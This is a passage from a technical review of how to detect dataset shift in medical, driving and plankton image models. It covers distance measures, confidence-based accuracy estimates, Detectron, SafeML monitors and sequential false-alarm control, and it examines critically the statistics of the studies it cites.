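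Kore and colleagues also argue for comparing images even when labels are available. Suppose a hospital checks its network each month on 90 men and 10 women, the same proportions as its patients, and finds 7 errors among the men and 2 among the women, an error rate of 9 percent. If the patients become 90 percent women but the monthly sample stays the same, the measured rate will still be 9 percent, while the true rate will be about 19 percent.

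### Features that change without affecting the outputs

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur and rotation. Across two networks and with 200 images per set, tests on features detected 97 percent of the changes, compared with 52 percent for tests on outputs.

The team then changed the features directly. The last layer of each network computes its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of 1,024 features. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to every image's features leaves all the outputs the same. The feature test detected all six changes of this kind, and the output test detected none. When the team altered real images, typically about 87 percent of the resulting change in the features (measured by squared distance) was also in directions that don't affect the five outputs they studied.

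Badea and colleagues also made the smallest changes to the features that would raise every output by a fixed amount. In two additional networks, the output test detected all four of the larger increases, but the feature test detected none of the six it was given. Feature tests can miss a small movement in exactly the direction that the network uses for its predictions, much as they missed many changes in prevalence on PadChest, so they are not simply more sensitive versions of output tests.

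## Whether a larger distance means lower accuracy

A hospital that detects a shift between the training images and its own will want to know how much accuracy its network has lost. It can calculate the distance between the two sets without labels. Researchers can use labeled collections from different hospitals, cities or days to test whether this distance predicts the drop in accuracy.

### Two hospitals far from the reference set

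*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) used Camelyon17, a collection of small patches from pathology slides at five hospitals, some showing tumour tissue and some not. The reference set was the 33,560 patches from three hospitals that used the same type of scanner. The target sets came from the other two hospitals, which used Hamamatsu and Philips scanners.

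The network was PathGen-CLIP, which was trained on 1.6 million pathology images paired with text, but not on Camelyon17. It turns a patch into 512 features and compares them with the features of two phrases, one for a tumour patch and one for a normal patch. It predicts the class whose phrase has the more similar features.

Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each target hospital and measured how far each batch's features lay from the reference set. They divided this distance by the average distance for 20 batches of the same size drawn from the reference set. One of their measures, the Mahalanobis distance, compares averages relative to how much the data vary in each direction.

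| | Hamamatsu hospital | Philips hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance, relative to baseline | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to baseline | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index (explained below) | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

A simple domain classifier also separated both hospitals' data from the reference set almost perfectly, so every measure detected a large shift at both hospitals. But the network got much worse at one hospital and slightly better at the other, which was the more distant of the two by Mahalanobis distance.

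The way the network makes its predictions explains how this can happen. Let z be a patch's features, and let t₁ and t₀ be the features of the tumour phrase and the normal phrase, all scaled to length 1. The predicted probability is

p(tumour) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α z·(t₁ − t₀)])

where α is a fixed constant. The prediction depends on z only through its component along one direction, t₁ − t₀, so the distances also count movement that can't affect it, as in the experiment by Badea's team. Even a shift along t₁ − t₀ leaves the AUC unchanged if it moves tumour and normal patches equally, because their ranking stays the same. The AUC falls when the two groups start to overlap, as they did at the Hamamatsu hospital.

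The factor of 25 probably overstates how unusual the two hospitals were. A batch drawn from the reference set differs from it only by chance, so larger batches would have made the baseline smaller and the factor larger. The distances between the three reference hospitals would have been a more informative baseline.

### What the confidence index adds

Guan and Zhou propose monitoring the network's confidence as well. Their index for n images with predicted tumour probabilities p₁, …, p_n is

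CDI = (2/n) Σ |p_i − 0.5|

It is 0 if every probability is 0.5, and 1 if every probability is 0 or 1. A second version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, instead of the distance from 0.5. In every batch from both hospitals, both versions changed in the same direction as the AUC.

These 40 successes are closer to two independent ones. Drawing 20 batches of 5,000 from the Hamamatsu hospital's 34,904 patches uses each patch nearly three times on average, so the batches mostly repeat one another. An index unrelated to performance would have put the two hospitals in the right order half the time. The index also moved about twice as far at the Philips hospital, where the AUC barely changed, so it indicated the direction of the change but not its size.

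Half of the patches in every batch showed tumour tissue, which is unlikely in routine use. Suppose a network assigns a tumour probability of 0.9 to every tumour patch and 0.2 to every normal patch. The index is 0.70 when the two types are equally common, but 0.62 when only 10 percent of patches show a tumour. This drop is larger than the one at the Hamamatsu hospital, although the network still classifies every patch correctly.

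The index also can't detect confident errors. If a fault replaced every probability p with 1 − p, the index would stay the same, while an AUC of 0.95 would become 0.05. A less extreme fault might make a network highly confident that stained debris is a tumour, and the index would then rise as performance fell.

Results from the two hospitals show that a large distance does not always mean a large loss of accuracy, but two hospitals are too few to establish that confidence is a reliable substitute for distance.

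### Studies in which distance and accuracy moved together

Several earlier studies found that larger distances did go with lower accuracy. The best-known measure in pathology is representation shift, from Stacke, Eilertsen and Unger in *Measuring Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2021). It uses the features of the network under test. A convolutional layer produces a set of grids for each image, called channels, and each channel records where one pattern occurs. Let a_c(x) be the average value of channel c for image x. Representation shift is the average Wasserstein distance over all C channels:

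R(S, T) = (1/C) Σ_c W₁(distribution of a_c in S, distribution of a_c in T)

Here S is the reference set and T the target set.

Stacke and colleagues found a high correlation between this measure and the drop in performance across many types of shift. The earlier *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (2019) also found a clear correlation, but not a one-to-one relation, because accuracy also depends on the layers after the features. *Towards Measuring Domain Shift in Histopathological Stain Translation in an Unsupervised Manner* (Nisar, Vasiljević and colleagues, 2022) found a strong correlation for changes of stain, using PixelCNN, a network that models images pixel by pixel.

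*WUDA* (Liu, Zhu and Tang, 2022) applied representation shift to street scenes. Its networks performed semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual score for this task is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, one divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to it by the number that either the network or the correct labels assign to it. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over the classes.

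The team trained a network on each of four collections, two of real photographs and two of computer graphics, and tested it on the other three. The correlation between representation shift and mIoU was −0.87 for networks with 16 classes and −0.74 for networks with 19, where −1 would mean that all points lie on a downward-sloping straight line. The team then tested one network, trained on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, on versions of the same German photographs with altered colours, filters or style, and found a correlation of −0.94.

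In a linear fit, representation shift accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in mean intersection over union (mIoU) among altered versions of one dataset, but only 76 or 55 percent among different datasets. The comparison among different datasets used only twelve pairs from four datasets, and each network appears in three of those pairs.

### An autoencoder as a warning system for cars

Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, trained an autoencoder on the same images as a segmentation network for cars. The autoencoder should rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The team scored each rebuilt image by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

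PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels (dB), and a fall of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times as large. The mismatch measure is the Wasserstein distance between the PSNR values of the training images and those of the new images.

They tested it with Cityscapes (from German cities), Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD, from the United States) and KITTI (from one German city and its surroundings). The table gives the mismatch and the drop in mIoU in percentage points, both relative to the training images.

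| Trained on | New images | Mismatch (dB) | Loss of mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes validation | 1.31 | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD validation | 8.29 | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD training | 8.53 | 58.1 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 | 30.1 |
| BDD | BDD validation | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| BDD | Cityscapes training | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| BDD | Cityscapes validation | 0.74 | 9.9 |
| BDD | KITTI | 3.77 | 9.7 |

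Löhdefink and colleagues report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.6 for the Cityscapes networks and 0.8 for the BDD networks, which the team calls a strong correlation. But each value is based on five sets of images, including the training set, whose mismatch and loss are zero by definition. Without the training set, tau falls to 0.33 and 0.67. If the other four sets were ranked at random, tau would be at least that high 38 and 17 percent of the time, respectively.

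All the errors in the ranking come from KITTI, which had the largest mismatch for both autoencoders but never the largest loss. The team concludes that reconstructing an image is more sensitive to a change of domain than segmenting it. That makes sense, because an autoencoder has to reproduce details such as fine texture that a segmentation network can ignore.

They therefore suggest using the ranking only up to a threshold, set at twice the mismatch of the validation set, and treating any larger shift as critical. For the Cityscapes networks, the threshold of 2.62 dB correctly separates the validation set from the three sets with losses of 30 points or more. For the BDD networks, the threshold of 1.02 dB would raise an alarm for KITTI, where the loss is 9.7 points, but accept the Cityscapes validation set, where the loss is 9.9 points. The rule works as a warning of unfamiliar images, but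 a carmaker couldn't use it to decide which losses are acceptable.

### Simulated towns and weather

A simulator can change one property of a street scene at a time. In *IDDA*, Alberti, Tavera and colleagues (2020) generated about a million labelled images in 105 settings, which combine seven towns, three kinds of weather and five vehicles with cameras at different heights. To measure the distance between two settings, they took 500 images from each, extracted features with a network trained on ImageNet, used PCA to reduce the features to 50 numbers per image, and compared the averages.

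The table gives mIoU scores in percent for three changes. It compares the average of four ordinary networks with the score of DISE, the best of four networks adapted using unlabelled images from the target setting.

| Change | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance | Ordinary networks | DISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a sports car to a jeep | 2.76 | 0.26 | 65 | 74 |
| From clear sunset to heavy rain at noon | 5.66 | 1.26 | 34 | 72 |
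| From a town to the countryside, both in rain | 6.46 | 1.06 | 17 | 47 |

The order of the three changes by Euclidean distance matches the order of the scores. Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the averages, wrongly ranks the weather change as the largest. Alberti and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, which would mean little with only three cases.

A more basic limit is that the distance can't predict how accuracy differs between segmentation networks, because it comes from a separate encoder and is the same for all of them. The last two columns show such a difference: under the same change of weather, one ordinary network scored 30 percent and DISE scored 72 percent.

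### Ten days in a Swiss lake

*Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues, 2024) examines a shift with no obvious cause. The images came from an underwater camera in the lake Greifensee, whose place, depth and settings stayed the same. The researchers trained classifiers for 35 classes, mostly kinds of plankton, and experts labelled up to 1,000 images from each of ten other days. One small network was 92 percent accurate on its original test set and 77 percent accurate on the new days.

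The class frequencies had changed, so the team worked out how much accuracy this alone would cost. If each class still looked the same, accuracy on a new day would be

expected accuracy = Σ_y (share of class y that day) × (share of class y that the network recognised in the original test)

The measured accuracy was consistently lower than this, by about as much as the whole drop, so the appearance of the plankton must have changed.

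To measure that change, Chen and colleagues described each image by 67 properties, such as size, shape and colour, and reduced these with PCA. They calculated the Hellinger distance along each component, separately for each class, and averaged the results. Days with larger distances had larger drops in F1 score, but the relation was weaker for accuracy. They describe the relation from their plots and give no coefficient.

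They also found that the Hellinger distance tracked the drops in accuracy better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance did. However, their printed formula for the Wasserstein distance sums the differences between matching histogram bins, which makes it a multiple of total variation, so the comparison doesn't show how well the real Wasserstein distance would have tracked them.

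Rare classes may explain part of the correlation. The team included classes with as few as ten images on the new days. A histogram of ten values is far from almost any reference histogram, and the team notes that rare classes tend to have low F1 scores. Rare classes could therefore have both large distances and large drops even if the plankton looked the same.

The method is hard to use mainly because separating the classes requires labels. When the team compared all images together without labels, the relation became much weaker. In the main text they describe it as reasonable for the F1 score, but in the appendix they conclude that neither score correlated well with the distance.

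### Why a relation holds for one kind of shift and fails for another

As a fault gets worse, both the distance and the loss usually grow. For example, more blur moves the features further from those of the training data and hides more of each lesion. With another fault, the same increase in distance may come with a larger or smaller increase in loss.

Suppose five levels of blur produce distances of 1 to 5, and accuracy falls by 2 points per unit of distance. Five levels of tint produce distances of 6 to 10, and accuracy falls by 0.2 points per unit. Within each group, distance and accuracy loss are perfectly correlated. Across all ten cases, the correlation is −0.39, because the tints have larger distances but reduce accuracy less. A hospital that had learned the relation from blurred images would expect a tint at distance 10 to lower accuracy by 20 points, but the actual drop would be 2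 points.

A similar problem appears when networks trained on simulated images are tested on real ones. Alberti and colleagues trained networks on two sets of simulated scenes. One set showed towns in clear weather from a car, much like the real photographs, and the other showed the countryside in heavy rain from a jeep and a bus. The table gives the Euclidean distance to three real collections, the mIoU of a standard network, and its mIoU when trained on the real collection itself.

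| Real collection | Distance from clear towns | mIoU | Distance from rainy countryside | mIoU | mIoU when trained on the real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary | 5.45 | 36.1 | 4.95 | 27.1 | 67.6 |
| Cityscapes | 7.44 | 32.7 | 8.24 | 16.8 | 62.9 |
| BDD | 7.62 | 24.2 | 7.76 | 17.5 | 52.7 |

For each training set, collections farther from it had lower scores. Across training sets, the relation fails for Mapillary, which was closer to the rainy countryside than to the clear towns but scored 9 points lower when the countryside was the training set. Its images come from many places and cameras, so their average may lie near the countryside scenes without the individual images resembling those scenes.

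The result also depends on the choice of score. Compared with networks trained on the real images, the networks trained on clear towns lost 31.5 points on Mapillary, 30.2 on Cityscapes and 28.5 on BDD. By that measure, Mapillary had the largest loss even though it was the closest collection. BDD's score is low partly because BDD is difficult even for a network trained on it.

Guan and Zhou used the tested network's own features, and the problem remained. A distance is most useful for predicting accuracy when a team has labelled examples of the same kind of shift at several strengths and has checked how its own network responds. A team that knows only the distance can't tell which relation between distance and accuracy applies, and the bound by Ben-David's team can't determine this without target labels.

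### Whether errors on simulated images carry over to real ones

Developers of driving systems often want to test a network on rare events, such as a child running into the road, for which they have few real images. For these tests, the network's average score on simulated images matters less than whether it fails in the same situations in simulation as it would on real roads.

Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, checked this by making pairs of images with the same content. They used a generator to turn the per-pixel class labels of 500 Cityscapes validation images into realistic street scenes. They then ran a segmentation network on each original image and its generated counterpart and compared the scores.

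The correlation between the mIoU on a real image and on its synthetic counterpart was 0.40, and 0.46 with 15,000 further images. For cars and people, it was about 0.7, which the team found surprisingly strong. It was low for the sky, even though the network segmented the sky well in both versions. Low correlations are common when scores hardly vary, because there are few real differences to reproduce.

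With such a correlation, synthetic tests would help a developer find weak spots, but passing one would be poor evidence that the network handles the real scene. If synthetic and real scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, about 27 percent of the scenes in the lowest-scoring tenth of synthetic images would also be in the lowest-scoring tenth of real images, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. A correlation of 0.7 raises that to about 47 percent.

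The larger set of images is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It had no human labels, so Rosenzweig and colleagues used another network's predictions as the correct answers. That network belongs to the same family as the one under test, so the two may share errors.

The team also trained a simple classifier to tell whether a segment of the network's output came from a real or a synthetic image. It did so easily, and even more easily when given only the segments that the network got completely wrong. The network therefore makes different kinds of errors on the two versions, even for classes where its average scores are similar. Many of the differences in the smaller set were at the edges of objects, which are probably hard for the generator to draw.

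Finally, the team applied the generator to labels from a driving simulator to create scenes that no camera had recorded. The mean score was 0.20, about 0.07 lower than for the synthetic Cityscapes images. These scenes have no real counterparts, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from harder traffic situations and how much from unrealistic layouts. The comparison of paired images supports the simulated test only if the simulator's street layouts resemble real ones.

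### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A team can estimate accuracy directly from the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, instead of translating a distance into a loss. If a network is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Networks are often overconfident, so two common methods use labelled reference images to adjust for this.

Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences in 2021. In its simplest form, it assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence does:

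estimated target accuracy = reference accuracy − (average reference confidence − average target confidence)

Suppose a network is 90 percent accurate on the reference set, and its average confidence falls from 93 percent there to 88 percent on the target set. Subtracting the 5-point drop in confidence from the reference accuracy gives an estimated accuracy of 85 percent on the target set.

Average thresholded confidence, introduced by Garg and colleagues in 2022, instead estimates accuracy from the share of images with low confidence. The developers choose a threshold so that the share of reference images below it equals the reference error rate. The share of target images below the same threshold is the estimated target error. In the example, suppose the threshold is 0.70, with 10 percent of reference images below it. If 18 percent of target images are below it, the estimated accuracy is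 82 percent.

The confidence index of Guan and Zhou is the first method in another form. With two classes, confidence is 0.5 + |p − 0.5|, so the index equals twice the average confidence minus 1. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the Hamamatsu hospital, so average confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points, and the difference of confidences would have predicted an equal drop in accuracy. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but an AUC loss of about 0.25 would normally go with a much larger drop in accuracy than that.

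The plankton study gives some support for using confidence. Average confidence was lower on days with lower accuracy, and it also fell as the Hellinger distance grew. When Chen and colleagues kept only predictions with confidence above 0.9, precision (the share of predictions for a class that are correct, averaged over classes) rose from 0.78 to 0.92, and 63 percent of the images remained classified.

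Both methods assume that the relation between confidence and correctness holds in the new domain. The difference of confidences works only if any overconfidence stays the same on average. Thresholded confidence works only if the share of images below the threshold still matches the error rate, though these needn't be the images the network gets wrong. If a new scanner causes the network to confidently classify half of all lesions as healthy, average confidence may rise, and both methods would tend to predict higher accuracy. A team can test the assumption on labelled data with the kinds of shift it expects.

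### Training classifiers to disagree

A network may be confident about an image even though its training data don't determine the answer. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, look for such cases by training other classifiers that fit the training data equally well but give different answers from the network on the new images. If such classifiers are easy to train, the training data give little support for the network's predictions on those images.

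Their test, called Detectron, works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to give correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the original network on the target images.
2. Set aside the target images on which it disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat this up to five times.
3. Record the share of target images on which at least one classifier disagreed with the network.
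4. Do the same with 100 random sets of unused reference images, each as large as the target set.
5. Report a shift if the disagreement rate for the target set is higher than in 95 percent of the reference sets.

The training data must take priority, or the new classifiers would disagree everywhere. The method therefore gives each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of target images. With 20 target images, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, which is less than classifying one more training image correctly.

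For a task with N classes, the loss for disagreement on image x is

−[1/(N − 1)] Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except the one the original network predicts

where g_c(x) is the new classifier's probability for class c. The loss is smallest when the new classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the other classes. This makes its predictions uncertain as well as different, so a second version of the test uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the entropy of the combined predictions on the two sets.

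Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17 and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The table gives the detection rate, as a percentage of 100 trials, for each number of target images.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 20 | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 56 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Detectron, disagreement rate | 37 | 54 | 83 | 97 | 100 | 96 |
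| Ordinary group of networks, entropy | 33 | 52 | 68 | 14 | 26 | 82 |
| Black-box shift detection | 7 | 5 | 12 | 16 | 38 | 87 |
| MMD with a deep kernel | 24 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 62 | 69 |
| Domain classifier | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 59 |

With ten pathology patches, Detectron found the shift in 97 percent of trials, while the best of the older tests found it in 42 percent. On CIFAR-10.1, with 10 or 20 images, an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks did nearly as well as Detectron.

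As the team added classifiers, the network's accuracy rose on the images where every classifier still agreed with it. The network was therefore more likely to have misclassified the images on which classifiers disagreed with it early.

However, these results don't show that Detectron can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. Every shift in the table lowered the original classifiers' performance, so a test that detected all shifts, harmful or not, would have done equally well. Despite its title, the theorem behind the method shows only that a higher disagreement rate on unseen target images implies a covariate shift, not that the shift is harmful. The theorem also requires separate target images for training and for measuring disagreement. The practical test uses the same images for both to save data, and relies on the 100 reference sets to limit false alarms.

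Like any test without labels, Detectron can't detect concept shift. Its results also depend on the type of classifier. A very simple one may be unable to disagree with the network on new images without making errors on the training data, even if the network gets them all wrong. If training goes on too long, the classifiers learn to disagree on almost everything in both sets. In one experiment, the gap between the sets was largest after about 50 training batches and then shrank.

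Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Training five classifiers on CIFAR-10 took about two minutes, so 100 reference sets would take a little over three hours, and a team can prepare them in advance. But the team has to keep the original training data and train new classifiers for each target set, which could be difficult for a hospital that bought its network from a supplier.

Rosenfeld and Garg's error bound and the 2025 monitor by Nguyen's team also rely on disagreement. The monitor doesn't need new classifiers for each target set, and its tests on harmless shifts provide the kind of evidence that Detectron lacks. Images from the Philips hospital in Camelyon17 would be a demanding further test, because they were far from the reference set but PathGen-CLIP still classified them well.

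## Repeating the comparison while the network is in use

A single comparison shows whether one collection of new images differs from the reference set. A camera can go out of focus a month later, so a team that relies on these comparisons has to repeat them. Software that does this automatically is called a monitor. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) describes four stages in each repetition. The monitor selects a window of recent data, reduces each image to a summary such as its features, computes a statistic that compares the window with the reference set, and checks that statistic against a threshold. The team must also decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm.

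The reference set normally stays fixed. If a hospital compared each month's images with the previous month's, a lens that clouded over slowly might never trigger an alarm.

The length of the window is a compromise between having enough images and detecting a change quickly. Suppose a clinic takes 80 images a day and a fault affects all of them from Monday onwards. On Monday evening, a one-day window holds 80 images, all faulty, while a 30-day window holds 2,400, of which about 3 percent are faulty. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) defines its window by a duration and a stride, which is how far the window moves each time. A window of fixed duration contains fewer images in a quiet week, so the monitor has to allow for greater uncertainty.

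A short window also rarely resembles a random sample of the reference set, even when nothing is wrong. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a network that classifies photographs of animals. Its reference set includes photographs from both day and night, so every window recorded at night differs from it, and a strict test would raise an alarm each time. They propose recording a context, such as the time of day, and counting only differences that the context doesn't explain. In the simplest version, a team compares new night images only with the night images in the reference set.

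### How SafeML turns a distance into a decision

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed one of the best-known monitors designed for safety. It works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on trusted, labelled data and measure its accuracy.
2. For each class, store the cumulative distribution of every feature.
3. In use, collect unlabelled inputs in a buffer until there are enough to compare.
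4. Group the buffered inputs by the class the classifier predicts, and compute each feature's cumulative distribution within each group.
5. Measure the distance between the stored and the new distributions, and convert it into an estimate of accuracy.
6. If the distance is small, accept the classifier's output. If it is slightly too large, collect more data. If it is much too large, hand over to a person or a backup system, for example by asking the driver to take control of the car.

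The distances include the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the Wasserstein distance and several related measures. Grouping by predicted class makes the method less sensitive to harmless changes in class frequencies. If a car passes more stop signs than usual but the signs look the same and the network recognises them, the distribution within the "stop" group hardly changes. But if fog makes the network mistake other signs for stop signs, those images enter the "stop" group and increase its distance from the training data.

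Converting distance to accuracy is the weak step. Aslansefat and colleagues start from a classifier that separates two classes with a cutoff, whose error rate depends on the distance between the two classes' distributions. They then use the same distance measures to compare old and new data from one class. The derivation doesn't show how this second distance affects the error rate, so experiments have to establish that relationship.

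The first experiments used artificial data with two features and two classes, arranged in patterns such as a spiral. On one pattern, the KS estimate of accuracy was about 93 percent for four good classifiers, slightly below their lowest accuracy over ten rounds of testing, which was between 97 and almost 100 percent. The estimate was far too high for the fifth, a linear classifier that can't represent the pattern. Its estimated accuracy was 77 percent, but its lowest true accuracy was 51 percent. A combined Wasserstein and Anderson–Darling distance gave an even higher estimate of 99 percent for the same classifier.

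Aslansefat and colleagues also used simulated network traffic containing cyberattacks, and found that the distances were related to the classifiers' accuracy. None of these data were images. The training and validation data for the artificial patterns came from the same source, so those tests show whether the distances can expose a poor classifier, which is easier to create than a realistic shift. The team calls the results preliminary.

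### Choosing SafeML's window and threshold

The original method left the buffer size and the threshold to the user. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) chose the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a classifier of driving styles in the car simulator CARLA, the analysis gave 91 samples. They added a margin of about 30 percent and used 120, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames per second.

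To set the threshold, they measured how far the classifier's known errors lay from the training data, then raised that value in small steps until false alarms became rare enough. This worked for most distance measures when the simulated driver was moderately careful, but much less well when the driver was dangerous. The evaluation was also lenient because it left out batches of intermediate accuracy. It counted a batch as bad only if the classifier got every sample wrong, and as good if it got at least 80 percent right.

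Farhad's team then applied the method to photographs of German traffic signs, using features from the network's last layer. With enough images, a threshold completely separated the correctly classified images from the errors. However, most of the errors were signs from a class that the team had deliberately left out of training. Sorting images into correct and incorrect groups also requires labels, and a real buffer would contain a mix of both.

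Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, tested mixed batches of 50 traffic-sign images. They used PCA to reduce 100 last-layer features to 11, and these 11 separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than pixels did. They also replaced the yes-or-no threshold with an estimated error rate. They made calibration batches with different shares of misclassified images, measured each batch's distance from the training data and fitted a curve relating distance to error rate. With this estimate, a carmaker could tolerate less uncertainty near a school than on a motorway.

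The calibration images had artificial fog and frost. The table shows the results for three combinations of corruption when an estimated error rate above 50 percent triggered an alarm. A missed batch is one whose true error rate was above 50 percent without triggering an alarm.

| Corruption | KS alarms | False | Missed | Wasserstein alarms | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | 11 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
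| Frost and snow | 14 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Motion blur and defocus | 13 | 5 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

Every KS alarm was correct with the corruptions used for calibration, but 12 of its 27 alarms were false with the other two combinations. This fits the earlier results for hospitals and street scenes, where the relation between distance and accuracy depended on the kind of shift. The counts are small and not entirely consistent. Correct alarms plus missed batches should add up to the same number of bad batches for every distance, but in the first row they add up to 12 for KS and 9 for Wasserstein.

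Later work has applied SafeML to robotics and to drones that inspect wind turbines, and the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites it, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts SafeML to quantum computing, acknowledges that setting the threshold is still a challenge.

### How false alarms add up

A hospital that runs a test at the 5 percent level every day should expect

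365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

false alarms a year even if nothing ever changes. The chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Staff who investigate a dozen of these and find nothing may well ignore the alarm that matters.

A Bonferroni correction for 365 tests lowers the significance level for each to about 0.00014, which limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5 percent. As with the separate tests on each pixel, the stricter level makes each test less sensitive, so a KS test needs about 2.6 times as many images to detect the same gap.

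Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring without any shift, using a census table with 14 columns. The worst method was the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking. It sorts values into bins and compares the shares p_i and q_i in the reference and target sets:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) log(q_i / p_i)

PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 rows a day, on 12 days with 150 rows, and on fewer than 2 days with 200. This happened because the alarm threshold was fixed at 0.2 regardless of sample size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/n for n rows, which is 0.18 for 50 rows, almost at the threshold, but only 0.045 for 200.

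Singh's other results are harder to interpret. The KS test raised fewer than 0.5 false alarms per 30 days, although even one test a day at the 5 percent level should raise 1.5 on average. The detailed results are also identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh concludes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The software may have applied the same threshold both times.

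Overlapping windows cause a different problem. If a window holds the latest 500 images and moves forward one image at a time, consecutive tests share 499 of them, so their results are nearly the same. In *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) point out that the usual fixed thresholds can then make false alarms far rarer than intended. As a result, the monitor takes longer than necessary to detect real shifts.

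They choose how often false alarms may occur and find the matching thresholds by simulation. Suppose a team accepts one false alarm per 5,000 images on average. It simulates many streams without a shift by sampling from the reference set, then runs the monitor on them. At each step, it sets the threshold so that one in 5,000 of the streams without an earlier alarm triggers one. The threshold changes while the first window is being replaced and then stays constant. This makes a false alarm equally likely at every step.

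### Tests that stay valid at every moment

An ordinary test doesn't allow teams to check the evidence after every image and stop as soon as it is strong enough, though many would prefer to. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022) repeated a permutation test as the sample grew from 50 to 600, and the chance of at least one false alarm rose above the intended level.

Sequential tests by betting avoid the problem. Shekhar and Ramdas developed the two-sample version in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021), and Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, adapted it to images by using a classifier. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money. In each round, a fair coin decides whether the next image comes from the reference data or the new data. A domain classifier guesses which, and the gambler stakes a fraction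 λ of the money on its guess. After round t, the gambler's wealth is

K_t = K_{t−1}(1 + λf_t)

where f_t is +1 if the guess was right and −1 if it was wrong. Without a shift, no classifier can beat the coin, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the gambler does. If the data have changed and the classifier has learned how, the wealth tends to grow exponentially. The test reports a shift when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent level.

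Ville's inequality guarantees that, without a shift,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

When the wealth starts at 1 unit, it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would finish with more than 20 × 0.05 = 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit holds for the entire life of the test, however often anyone checks it.

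Suppose the classifier is right 60 percent of the time and the gambler stakes a fifth of the money. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by

0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020

per image on average, so it takes about 150 images to reach 20. A conventional test of the same classifier would need about 70 images for an even chance of detection, but the team would have to fix that number in advance and test only once.

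The loss of sensitivity can be substantial. *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) reports one experiment in which a betting test detected 17 to 67 percent of artificial shifts, depending on the data stream, while a generic sequential test detected 79 to 89 percent. A team that knows when monitoring will end can recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the alarm threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a threshold below 1/α can be enough for a fixed period, though the guarantee may fail if monitoring continues afterwards.

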